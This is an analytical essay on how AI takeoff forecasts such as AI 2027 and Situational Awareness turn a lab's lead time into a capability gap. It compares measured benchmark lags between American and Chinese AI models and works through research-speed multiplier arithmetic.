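# How AI takeoff scenarios turn a lab's lead time into a capability gap

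## The forecasts and the quantities they compare

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing part of the work of skilled people to doing all of it, and then to doing it far better than any person could. Forecasters' estimates of its length range from a few months to a few decades. Many expect that when takeoff begins, several companies and at least the United States and China will be pursuing the technology, with one project somewhat ahead of the others.

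A two-month lead could matter much more during a takeoff than in ordinary times, because AI systems would by then be doing much of the research that improves AI systems. In ordinary times, a company whose model is two months ahead wins some customers before its rival releases something as good. But if a project can fit a year of research into a month, a rival two months behind it is missing two years of work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that in a rapid takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Whether it would be depends on how fast the leader is moving, how fast the follower can move, and how much the follower can copy.

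### Three forecasts

The most detailed of the forecasts is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, wrote its content with the forecaster Eli Lifland and the researchers Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it readable, according to the project's *About Us* page. The team found most claims about the future of AI too vague to check, so they wrote a story with specific dates and numbers about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

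Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024. He had been on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and before that he had researched economic growth at Oxford, according to his Stanford Digital Economy Lab biography (2024). He said he wrote the series because virtually nobody was "pricing in" what was coming. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) points out that he was also raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. This is a reason to check his numbers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

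The oldest of the three is Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a draft report written for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy and presented at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, in March 2023. Davidson wanted to know whether human-level AI would arrive suddenly or after years of systems nearly as capable. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate 100%. He did not study races between projects, but later work, including the calculations behind *AI 2027*, uses his equations for how research effort turns into progress.

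*AI 2027* is a narrative scenario, one chain of events told in order. Its writers worked forward period by period until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played companies and governments. Davidson built a simulation model, a set of equations with adjustable inputs, including how much computing power human-level AI would take to train, how fast investment rises, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. He ran it many times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values. According to the report on Open Philanthropy's site, the move from 20% to 100% took less than about three years in half the runs, less than ten months in a tenth of them, and more than twelve years in another tenth. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone change an input and see the result.

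Nobody can rerun a story that way. If Chinese spies failed to steal OpenBrain's model in February 2027, someone would have to rewrite every later month by judgment. But a story can include the actions of spies and presidents, which no equation models well. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific case in detail is useful even when that exact case is unlikely. So a two-month lead in *AI 2027* reflects a judgment about what is plausible and has no error bars of its own.

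The two kinds of forecast overlap. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, uses a simulation to estimate how long each stage of takeoff would take. The scenario's writers regarded 2027 as the single most likely year, with somewhat later median estimates. A newer simulation, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model did. The steps from a lead to a gap can be examined without settling when they start.

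### From a time lag to a capability gap

The *time lag*, or lead time, is how long ago the leader was at the level the follower has reached now. In the scenario, trailing American companies release systems in July 2027 that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, so they are about six months behind. This lag is measured against OpenBrain's internal models. Comparing only the products on sale could give a different figure, because OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself.

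The *capability gap* is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at the same moment. For example, the leader's AI might be able to run a research project alone while the follower's can only write code under supervision. Forecasters may measure this gap in different units.

Two cars on one road show how the quantities are related. If the second car passes every signpost ten seconds after the first, the lag is the same at any speed, but the distance between them grows from about 56 metres at 20 kilometres an hour to about 556 metres at 200.

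The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster an AI project's algorithms improve with AI help than they would with its human researchers alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as the number of weeks of research without AI that would equal one week with it. The figure covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so an AI that writes code thirty times faster than a person does not produce a multiplier of 30. It excludes progress from buying more chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, better algorithms account for about half of ordinary AI progress and chips keep arriving at the usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

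The matching unit of distance is the *human-only year*, the algorithmic progress a project's human researchers would make in a year without AI help. A project with a multiplier of 6 makes one human-only year of progress every two months.

The bare conversion follows from these definitions. The gap is the progress the leader made during the time lag:

capability gap (in human-only years) = time lag (in years) × the leader's average progress multiplier during the lag

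At a multiplier of 1, a two-month lag equals two months of human-only research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a multiplier of 25 for an AI that matches the best human researchers but works faster and in many copies. At that multiplier, the same lag equals 50 months of human-only research, or a little over four years.

The multiplier rises during a takeoff, so the calculation must use its average over the lag. If it climbed from 10 to 25 during those two months at a steady percentage rate, the average would be about 16 and the gap about 2.7 human-only years. Multiplying the lag by the leader's current multiplier overstates the gap whenever the leader has been accelerating.

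Aschenbrenner and Davidson use a different unit, *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A project that doubles its chips and makes its algorithms five times as efficient has ten times the effective compute, a gain of one order of magnitude. Davidson gives the example that one calculation with 2025 algorithms may be worth ten with 2020 algorithms.

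Converting between the units requires an estimate of how much algorithmic efficiency improves in a human-only year, and forecasters differ on this. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner puts the ordinary pace of algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude a year. Davidson has efficiency doubling roughly once a year, which is about 0.3 orders of magnitude. With a gap of just over four human-only years, the leader's algorithms are more than a hundred times as efficient as the follower's at Aschenbrenner's rate, and about eighteen times as efficient at Davidson's. Both figures start from the same two months and the same multiplier, so it is unsafe to compare headline gaps across forecasts without checking the unit.

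Both figures also assume that each human-only year produces as much progress as the one before, which none of these forecasters believes. Research has diminishing returns because researchers find the easy improvements first. Aschenbrenner describes the relation between total research effort and progress as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so progress depends on the proportion by which a project adds to its total. A project that has done forty years of research needs forty more to double its total, while one that has done ten needs only ten more. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates, four human-only years are enough to get from an AI that codes better than any person to one that can do all AI research at the level of the best people, but the same amount of work covers only about a fifth of the next step.

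Progress may also reach a limit. The AI Futures Project gives the example of the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. If ordinary research halves that cost every year and the multiplier then jumps to 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if only five to ten halvings are possible, progress on that measure would stop within about 18 to 37 days. A gap in human-only years therefore measures research done. The resulting difference in what the two projects' systems can do depends on where each project is on the curve.

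### How fast the follower moves

The conversion gives the capability gap at one moment. To project how the gap changes, a forecaster also needs a rule for how the follower progresses, and forecasters use two such rules.

Under a fixed-delay rule, the follower repeats the leader's path a set time later. If the delay is two months, the follower in August is where the leader was in June. The capability gap is the progress the leader made in the latest two months, so it widens while the leader accelerates and narrows when the leader slows down. If the leader hits a ceiling, the follower reaches it two months later and the gap closes. This rule is reasonable for a rival that has similar chips and staff and can find or copy the same ideas.

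Under an own-speed rule, the follower's own computing power, staff and any AI help it has set its pace. The quantity to watch is therefore its *relative speed*, which is its research speed at a given capability level divided by the leader's speed when it was at that level. Comparing the two projects' speeds on the same date gives the wrong answer. Suppose the leader's research now runs at 20 times the ordinary human pace and a rival's runs at 8 times. If the leader also ran at 8 times when its systems were as good as the rival's are now, the relative speed is 1 and the rival is at an earlier point on the same path. If the leader ran at 16 times at that stage, the relative speed is one half and the rival is falling further behind.

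The multipliers alone don't determine which case applies. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate every company's multiplier as if it had the leader's staff and chips, so two projects using the same AI get the same multiplier even if one has a tenth of the other's hardware. A chip shortage has to be accounted for separately, through relative speed.

Small differences in relative speed add up. If it stays constant, the arithmetic is simple:

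lag at the end = lag at the start + leader's time × (1 ÷ relative speed − 1)

If a leader needs six months to get through takeoff and a follower starts two months later, the gap at the finish depends on the follower's speed relative to the leader's. At a relative speed of 1, the follower finishes two months after the leader. At 0.5, it needs twelve months and finishes eight months after the leader. At 1.5, it needs four months and finishes at the same time as the leader.

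*Leakage*, any flow of the leader's progress to a follower, can make either rule fail. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. Aschenbrenner expects China to be able to steal key algorithms, and perhaps weights too, unless American labs tighten their security. Leakage can also happen without a crime, when a follower reads published research or trains its own model on the outputs of the leader's. Leakage can shorten the lag immediately, by moving the follower up to a level it had not reached by itself. It can also raise the follower's speed afterwards, since a better model helps more with research. *AI 2027* estimates that stealing Agent-1, the model before Agent-2, could speed up China's research by nearly 50%.

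Forecasters who accept all of this arithmetic can still reach opposite conclusions about who wins, because they use different assumptions. The four that matter most are how large the starting lead is, how much the leader's research speeds up during takeoff (and how soon diminishing returns limit that speedup), how many resources the follower can put into its own research, and how much leaks.

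## How large the starting lead is assumed to be, and what has been measured

Of the three forecasts, only *AI 2027* gives a starting lead in months between particular projects.

| Forecast | Follower | Starting lag |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Other American companies, late 2025 | 3–9 months behind OpenBrain |
| *AI 2027* | DeepCent, mid-2026 | About 6 months behind OpenBrain's best models |
| *Situational Awareness* | China | No fixed figure; Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of "mere months" could decide the outcome |
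| Davidson's compute-centric model | None | None, because Davidson did not model a race |

The assumed lead of 3 to 9 months over other American companies began as a storytelling device. The AI Futures Project did not want to single out a real company, so its writers invented a leading one, OpenBrain, and imagined the others that far behind it.

In AI 2027, DeepCent lags because it is short of chips. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, from smuggled, older and Chinese-made chips. A collective led by DeepCent uses almost half of that, or a little under 6% of the world total. OpenBrain's share in 2026 is about a fifth measured by cost, or a sixth measured by electricity use. DeepCent therefore starts six months behind with roughly a third of OpenBrain's hardware, and stays well behind until the theft of OpenBrain's weights in early 2027.

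### Why *AI 2027* has one leader

Lifland said on AXRP that the team left OpenBrain alone in front mostly for practical reasons. When they began drafting in early 2024, OpenAI was probably ahead, and their default was to predict that the future would look similar. The race seemed tighter by the time they were close to publishing, but adding a second leading company would have changed every later event in the story.

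Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team could probably have predicted this. OpenAI had been ahead mostly because it started using far more computing power before the others. He said that if the team had guessed that computing power would not stay concentrated in one company, they should also have guessed that the race would be close.

The single leader in *AI 2027* is therefore an assumption left over from early 2024. The takeoff calculations don't produce it, so the scenario isn't evidence that takeoff creates one dominant company. Steven Veld, a researcher the project mentored, later wrote a scenario with several competing companies.

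### How close the American companies have been

The most useful record for checking this is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together, choosing the values that best predict all the scores. Unlike a plain average, this method accounts for some tests being harder than others. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

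In Epoch's table of scores, Google took first place from OpenAI on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI regained it on 11 December with GPT-5.2, lost it on 19 February 2026 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and regained it on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro. The lead changed hands four times in about fifteen weeks, and Google held it for 23 days the first time and 14 days the second.

Counting these changes probably exaggerates how often the real lead moved. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, but Epoch's uncertainty range for each model is about ten points wide, so it is safer to call the two companies level. Anthropic was also close. Its Opus 4.6 scored 1.4 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, a gap of about five weeks at the usual rate of progress.

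Companies outside the leading group were further behind. Meta's Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026 with a score that OpenAI had passed two to four months earlier, a gap at the low end of the scenario's range. But *AI 2027* has no such leading group. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) still counted three American frontier companies in November.

### How far behind Chinese models have been

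Every model that has held first place on Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

Two government bodies also measure the lag. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests major Chinese models after their release, and in July 2026 it published one of its fullest evaluations, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its first public estimate of the lag in hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* All of these evaluators look for the earlier American model, or the earlier point on the American trend, that matches the follower's newest model. This gives the time lag defined above, but measured between release dates.

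Many of the comparisons concern open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the strongest ones are Chinese.

| Measured by | Published | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight models, general index | 3 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months on average |
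| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |

Epoch AI's figure of four months looks like the low end. Epoch put the average difference in scores over the same period at eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At 14 points a year, eight points is nearly seven months of progress.

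Lag is hard to measure partly because companies release models in jumps. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, slightly more than GPT-5 and slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro. It appeared eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro, so any figure between five and eight months is defensible for its lag.

The choice of tests matters even more. Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, placed the model's coding ability between those of two Anthropic models released in the previous two months. CAISI rated its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On three public sets of competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 and the best American models all scored between 95% and 100%, so those tests barely distinguished them. On CAISI's unpublished test, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language,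 GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. This result deserves more weight than the public ones because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

The same thing happened with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated its lag on two broader measures. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary calculation of its Epoch score. Its lag in hacking is less certain, because CAISI estimated it from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

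AISI warns against applying its figures to anything except hacking, and its two kinds of hacking test gave different results. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Its overall range for the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, but AISI did not assume that open models would soon match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

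Later figures don't show the lag continuing to shrink. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes estimates of six to seven months for hacking (October 2026) and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning (September). In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, partly because of export controls. That is a journalist's analysis of where the lag may go, so it shouldn't be averaged with the measurements.

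Some reports give the gap as a percentage. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. A percentage gap in scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise, and sometimes it means very little. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index, based on votes in which people choose the better of two answers. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. The zero point on this scale is arbitrary, so only the difference between ratings is meaningful. A 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

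### Whether the follower is keeping pace

A lag measured by looking back can differ a lot from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, as it does for Kimi K3. scaling01 extended Moonshot's past trend and estimated that the company would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, about eight and a half months after Anthropic announced it.

These dates suggest that Moonshot advances at roughly 0.4 times the speed of the American frontier. The frontier went from Kimi K3's level to Mythos Preview in about two months, between early February and early April, and Moonshot would need a little over five months to cover the same distance. This is weak evidence about a takeoff because it depends on one unusually large jump, on models from two different American companies, and on a trend line that may not hold. But a steady five-month lag could not produce these numbers,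 and *AI 2027*'s six-month figure doesn't account for a widening lag.

### Released models and internal ones

All of these figures are for models that outsiders can test. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain speeds up research with models it uses internally, and Lifland told AXRP that these were often at least a few months ahead of anything the public could see.

Mythos Preview shows that such a delay can happen. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. The company announced it on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners. Fable 5, which has a similar score on Epoch's index, reached the public on 9 June, fifteen weeks after employees got access to Mythos Preview.

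Converted to Epoch's scale, Mythos Preview scores about 161. The best released model in late February, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6. The difference is nearly four months of progress at the usual rate, so Anthropic may have been ahead of both Google and OpenAI while those two were trading first place in the public rankings. This is uncertain because the estimate for Mythos Preview runs from 158 to 166, the February version may have been weaker than the April one, and Google and OpenAI may have had better models that nobody outside the companies had tested.

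Lifland expects a closer race to shorten the delay between internal use and release. This is plausible because a company that waits may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. But Anthropic still waited in early 2026, when the race was already close. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty over what those models could do in hacking and weapons development. If so, outsiders may have the most trouble checking how the most dangerous models rank.

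Release dates give the right lag between countries if American and Chinese companies hold models back equally long. If a Chinese company releases its model immediately and an American one waits fifteen weeks, a six-month lag by release date means an actual lag of more than nine months. Measurements may also overstate the lag, because tests of open-weight models could miss the strongest Chinese work. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models private.

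### The same lag with much less hardware

Two models with equal scores can belong to projects with very different resources. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests and estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. At that ratio, China has at most about 6% of the world total, half of what *AI 2027* assumed for mid-2026. But the two estimates may not count the same chips. According to Anthropic, some Chinese companies train their models in data centres in Southeast Asia, and a count by country could easily assign those chips to another country.

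Benchmarks don't measure how many model copies or experiments a company can run, and both would affect research speed during a takeoff. If the leader needs a year for takeoff, a follower that starts six months behind and moves at half the leader's speed finishes 18 months behind. Benchmark scores from the first day of the takeoff would not show that the lag would triple.

By one estimate, hardware alone should already have produced a longer lag. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that a sixteenfold hardware advantage would normally give a lead of about 13 months, and that copying from American models' outputs closes about half of that gap. This is a second-hand report of a model-based estimate, so the exact split is uncertain.

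Anthropic expects the hardware gap to widen. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic believes America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if the US government tightens export controls and stops the copying. That range is a policy goal rather than a measurement, and Anthropic competes with the companies these measures would restrict. It claims only that American models are now "at least several months ahead".

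### Which starting assumptions hold up

*AI 2027* predicted in April 2025 that the leading Chinese company would be about six months behind in mid-2026, and CAISI's overall result for GLM-5.2 in June 2026 was almost exactly that. Other broad measurements from 2026 are mostly between four and eight months. The scenario's account of the hardware looks less accurate, because China appears to have reached the predicted lag with a smaller share of the world's chips than the scenario predicted. Aschenbrenner's looser assumption, a lead of months, also fits the measured gap between the US and China.

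Judged by their released models, the leading companies have been weeks apart, and their order has changed repeatedly. The assumption that one American company is at least three months ahead of every rival is therefore out of date. A forecast starting from late 2026 should have several American companies near the front unless there is reason to expect one of them to pull away, such as a large internal advance that has not been made public.

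A lead of weeks could still matter late in a takeoff. If AI makes research 25 times faster, a five-week lag equals about 2.4 years of research at the human-only pace.

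## AI 2027: how a two-month lag becomes a gap in research speed

In early 2026, Agent-1 helps OpenBrain's researchers improve algorithms 1.5 times as fast as they would alone. A rival two months behind therefore lacks the equivalent of three months of research by humans alone. By August 2027, this speedup has reached 25 times, and the same two-month lag amounts to about 2.7 years of human-only research.

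The AI Futures Project gives the multiplier at six points in the story:

| Date | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a coding and research assistant | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training in research skills | 10 |
| August 2027 | The first superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
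| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | About 50 |

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder at 30 times human speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast, because the company would have to wait for experiments to finish and rely on people to choose good ones even if coding were instant. In June, research would slow by half if the human researchers left.

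By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at about 50 times human thinking speed. It has one and a half times as many copies as in March, and each is less than twice as fast as before, but the research speed multiplier is more than twelve times as high. Most of the increase must therefore come from choosing better experiments and learning more from them, which AI researchers call *research taste*. Much of the dispute over the forecast is about how far AI can improve its research taste.

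The supply of chips still grows at its usual rate, so overall AI progress speeds up only about half as much as algorithmic progress. Overall progress is 5.5 times as fast as usual in June and 13 times as fast in August. In response, OpenBrain gives up on new giant training runs in June and keeps training the model it already has.

Chips still matter for running experiments, and DeepCent has fewer of them than OpenBrain. In August, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%, nearly all of which DeepCent uses. DeepCent therefore has about half of OpenBrain's hardware, up from about a third in mid-2026. It is two months behind, its AI gives it a multiplier of 10, and it moves at half OpenBrain's pace. The AI Futures Project attributes the slower pace mainly to the shortage of chips.

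### How Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the pace

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide takeoff into three steps between four milestones. A *superhuman coder* can do the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A *superhuman AI researcher* can do the same for all AI research, including deciding what to study. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better at AI research than any human, and a *superintelligence* is vastly better at every cognitive task. "Vastly better" means twice as far above the best person as the best person is above the median one.

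For each step, AI 2027 estimates how long OpenBrain's human researchers would need with a fixed supply of chips and no AI help, then divides that time by the research speed multiplier. Lifland gave a rough example on AXRP in which work that would take humans alone three years takes three-fifths of a year at five times the speed.

This division is valid because it compares humans and AI working on the same remaining problems. Lifland said the team got this wrong in its separate forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. That forecast counted a doubling of research speed as a doubling of progress, ignoring that later improvements are harder to find. A multiplier of 2,000 means progress is 2,000 times as fast as people would manage at that late stage, when human progress could be much slower than it is today.

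The multiplier also rises within each step, so Kokotajlo and Lifland simulate a gradual increase:

| Step | Human-only time: median (80% interval) | Multiplier, start to end | Simulated time: median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5–10), plus a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years (0–0.95) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3–380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years (0.04–56) |
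| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years (0.01–over 100) |

The four-year estimate depends on what a superhuman coder would still lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that it would lack nothing. They give a 55% chance that it would lack skills that better training environments could teach, which might take human engineers two to five years. They give the remaining 30% to a scientific obstacle, such as a learning method that needs too much data, and guess that overcoming it would take about five years.

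The 19 years come from a formula for diminishing returns, in which each doubling of all the research done so far improves the AI's research ability by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it takes ten human-only years to build an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher, and five more to reach the superhuman researcher. Those five years multiply the total by 1.5, from 10 to 15. The step to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large by definition, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, to about 34 years, which is 19 more than 15. If reaching the superhuman researcher took ten more years instead of five, the same formula would give 60 years instead of 19.

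AI 2027 extends this formula to get the 95 years for the last step. It describes the upper end of a million years as probably too high, but doesn't rule out that progress would slow dramatically without more computing power for training.

### Where the multipliers come from

The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder depends mostly on using chips better. If coding takes almost no time, a company can concentrate its chips on the most promising project, run smaller experiments, and catch bugs before they ruin a run. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a range for each effect, combined them to get 5.8, and settled on 5.

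AI 2027 uses three methods to estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up AI research. Multiplying separate effects again gives a factor of 417, which the forecast treats as too high. The other two methods give 26 and 24, so it uses 25.

The calculation behind the figure of 26 starts with an estimate of how fast researchers could work with a tenth of their computing power. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was 60% of normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they expected researchers at leading companies to depend more on computing power.

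AI 2027 then considers what would happen if every researcher worked 30 times faster with the same chips, leaving a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of work. It estimates that progress would speed up by only 22% of the full thirtyfold, or about 7 times. (Its formula gives 26%, or nearly 8 times, but the poll is too rough for the difference to matter.) Having 30 times as many researchers triples the result, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. AI 2027 then reduces the total because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots.

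The 24 comes from a survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI would improve if 30 AI copies of every employee worked at 30 times human speed. Answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average, because the question included progress from hardware, and multiplied it by 2.5 for the higher quality of the researchers.

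Beyond a multiplier of 25, the estimates depend on research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer for taste alone was 3.25 times. Two jumps of that size raise the multiplier about tenfold, from 25 to 250. They reached 2,000 by extending this further and reducing the result for diminishing returns.

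A survey of eight people is weak support for that factor of ten. A larger one would help only a little, because respondents can compare researchers they have worked with, but the estimate is about an ability that no researcher has.

The intervals in the table also leave out part of the uncertainty. Kokotajlo and Lifland varied the human-only times in their simulation but kept the multipliers fixed, even though their 90% range for the multiplier of 26 runs from 8 to 139. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected a slower takeoff. Their combined medians were a little over half a year for the first step and one year for the second, compared with 0.3 years for each in the simulation.

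### A follower two months behind

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe this calculation for a single project with no rival, and the two-month lag appears only in the scenario. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. Making takeoff twice as fast or slow would have meant rewriting much of the scenario, so the team changed little.

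The calculation below adds a follower and uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians, but they did not publish it. It assumes that the follower repeats the leader's path exactly two months later and that, within a step, each human-only year of progress raises the multiplier by the same percentage.

The time for one step is then:

time (in years) = human-only years ÷ ln(final multiplier ÷ initial multiplier) × (1 ÷ initial multiplier − 1 ÷ final multiplier)

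For the first step, this is 4 ÷ 1.61 × (0.20 − 0.04), or about 0.4 years, which is 4.8 months.

The follower's multiplier comes from the same formula. Under these assumptions, 1 divided by the multiplier falls linearly from 0.20 to 0.04 during the first step. Two months before the step ends, it is about 0.107, so the multiplier is a little over 9.

| When the leader reaches | Length of the step | Leader's multiplier | Follower's multiplier | Gap in human-only years |
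|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4.8 months | 25 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 3.6 months | 250 | 41 | 15 |
| Superintelligence | 1.9 months | 2,000 | 207 | 97 |

The last two step lengths match the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. The first is about a month longer than their median, partly because their simulation includes the 15% chance that the step takes no time.

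The first pair of multipliers, 25 and 9, is close to the story's figures for August, 25 and 10, so the story and the takeoff forecast agree on the gap in research speed that a two-month lag produces at that point. This agreement is a check on the arithmetic but doesn't independently support the forecast, because the same team chose both sets of numbers.

The follower's research speed falls from 37% of the leader's to 17% and then 10%, even though the lag between them stays at two months.

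The gap grows from 2.4 to 97 human-only years. This exaggerates the difference in what the AI systems can do, because later steps need much more research. Measured in steps between milestones, the follower's lag grows from about 0.6 of a step to 0.8 and then 1.1. When the leader has a superintelligence, the follower has almost built a superintelligent AI researcher, and it will have its own superintelligence two months later.

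The leader could do a lot in those two months. Lifland called two months "a very wide range" in a fast takeoff, and suggested that a company with better AI might buy chips from its rivals because it could get much more value from them. The follower would then have less hardware and could no longer match the leader's earlier pace. Whether the lag stays constant therefore depends on the leader's behaviour as well as on technology.

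### Whether DeepCent should fall further behind

DeepCent stays two months behind OpenBrain from August through October, but OpenBrain's research multiplier rises so quickly that the same lag represents a widening gap in research progress. The story gives no multiplier for October. If it grew at a constant rate from 50 in September to 250 in November, when OpenBrain builds a superintelligent AI researcher, it would be about 110 in October. The two-month lag would then equal about nine years of human-only research, up from 2.7 years in August.

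It's less clear that the lag should stay constant. The answer depends on what "half the pace" means.

DeepCent's multiplier of 10 is 40% of OpenBrain's 25. These multipliers leave out hardware differences, so DeepCent would be moving at less than half of OpenBrain's speed in August even with the same number of chips. OpenBrain had a multiplier of 10 in June. If "half the pace" only reflects DeepCent's less advanced AI, its relative speed is 1 and it stays two months behind. But then the chip shortage would not contribute to the slower pace, although the AI Futures Project names it as the main cause.

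If the chip shortage instead made DeepCent progress half as fast as OpenBrain did with equally good AI, DeepCent would make only one month's worth of OpenBrain's progress between August and October. It would reach OpenBrain's July level in October, three months behind.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimate of how chip supply affects research speed gives a result between these two. If a researcher with a tenth of the chips works at 40% of normal speed, the same formula puts a researcher with half the chips at about 76%. DeepCent would then be about two and a half months behind in October, which is reasonable to round to two in a story. But that estimate is for human researchers, and AI researchers that can write code almost instantly would spend more of their time waiting for chips, so halving the supply would probably slow them more.

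The earlier part of the story also suggests that DeepCent does research more slowly than OpenBrain. If stealing Agent-2 in February brought DeepCent roughly level, it then took six months to make the progress OpenBrain made in four. It was moving at about two-thirds of OpenBrain's speed, even with a spy still sending it algorithmic secrets. If DeepCent kept up that speed after the Americans caught the spy in August, it would be nearly three months behind by October. China's leaders in the story also expect the gap to widen.

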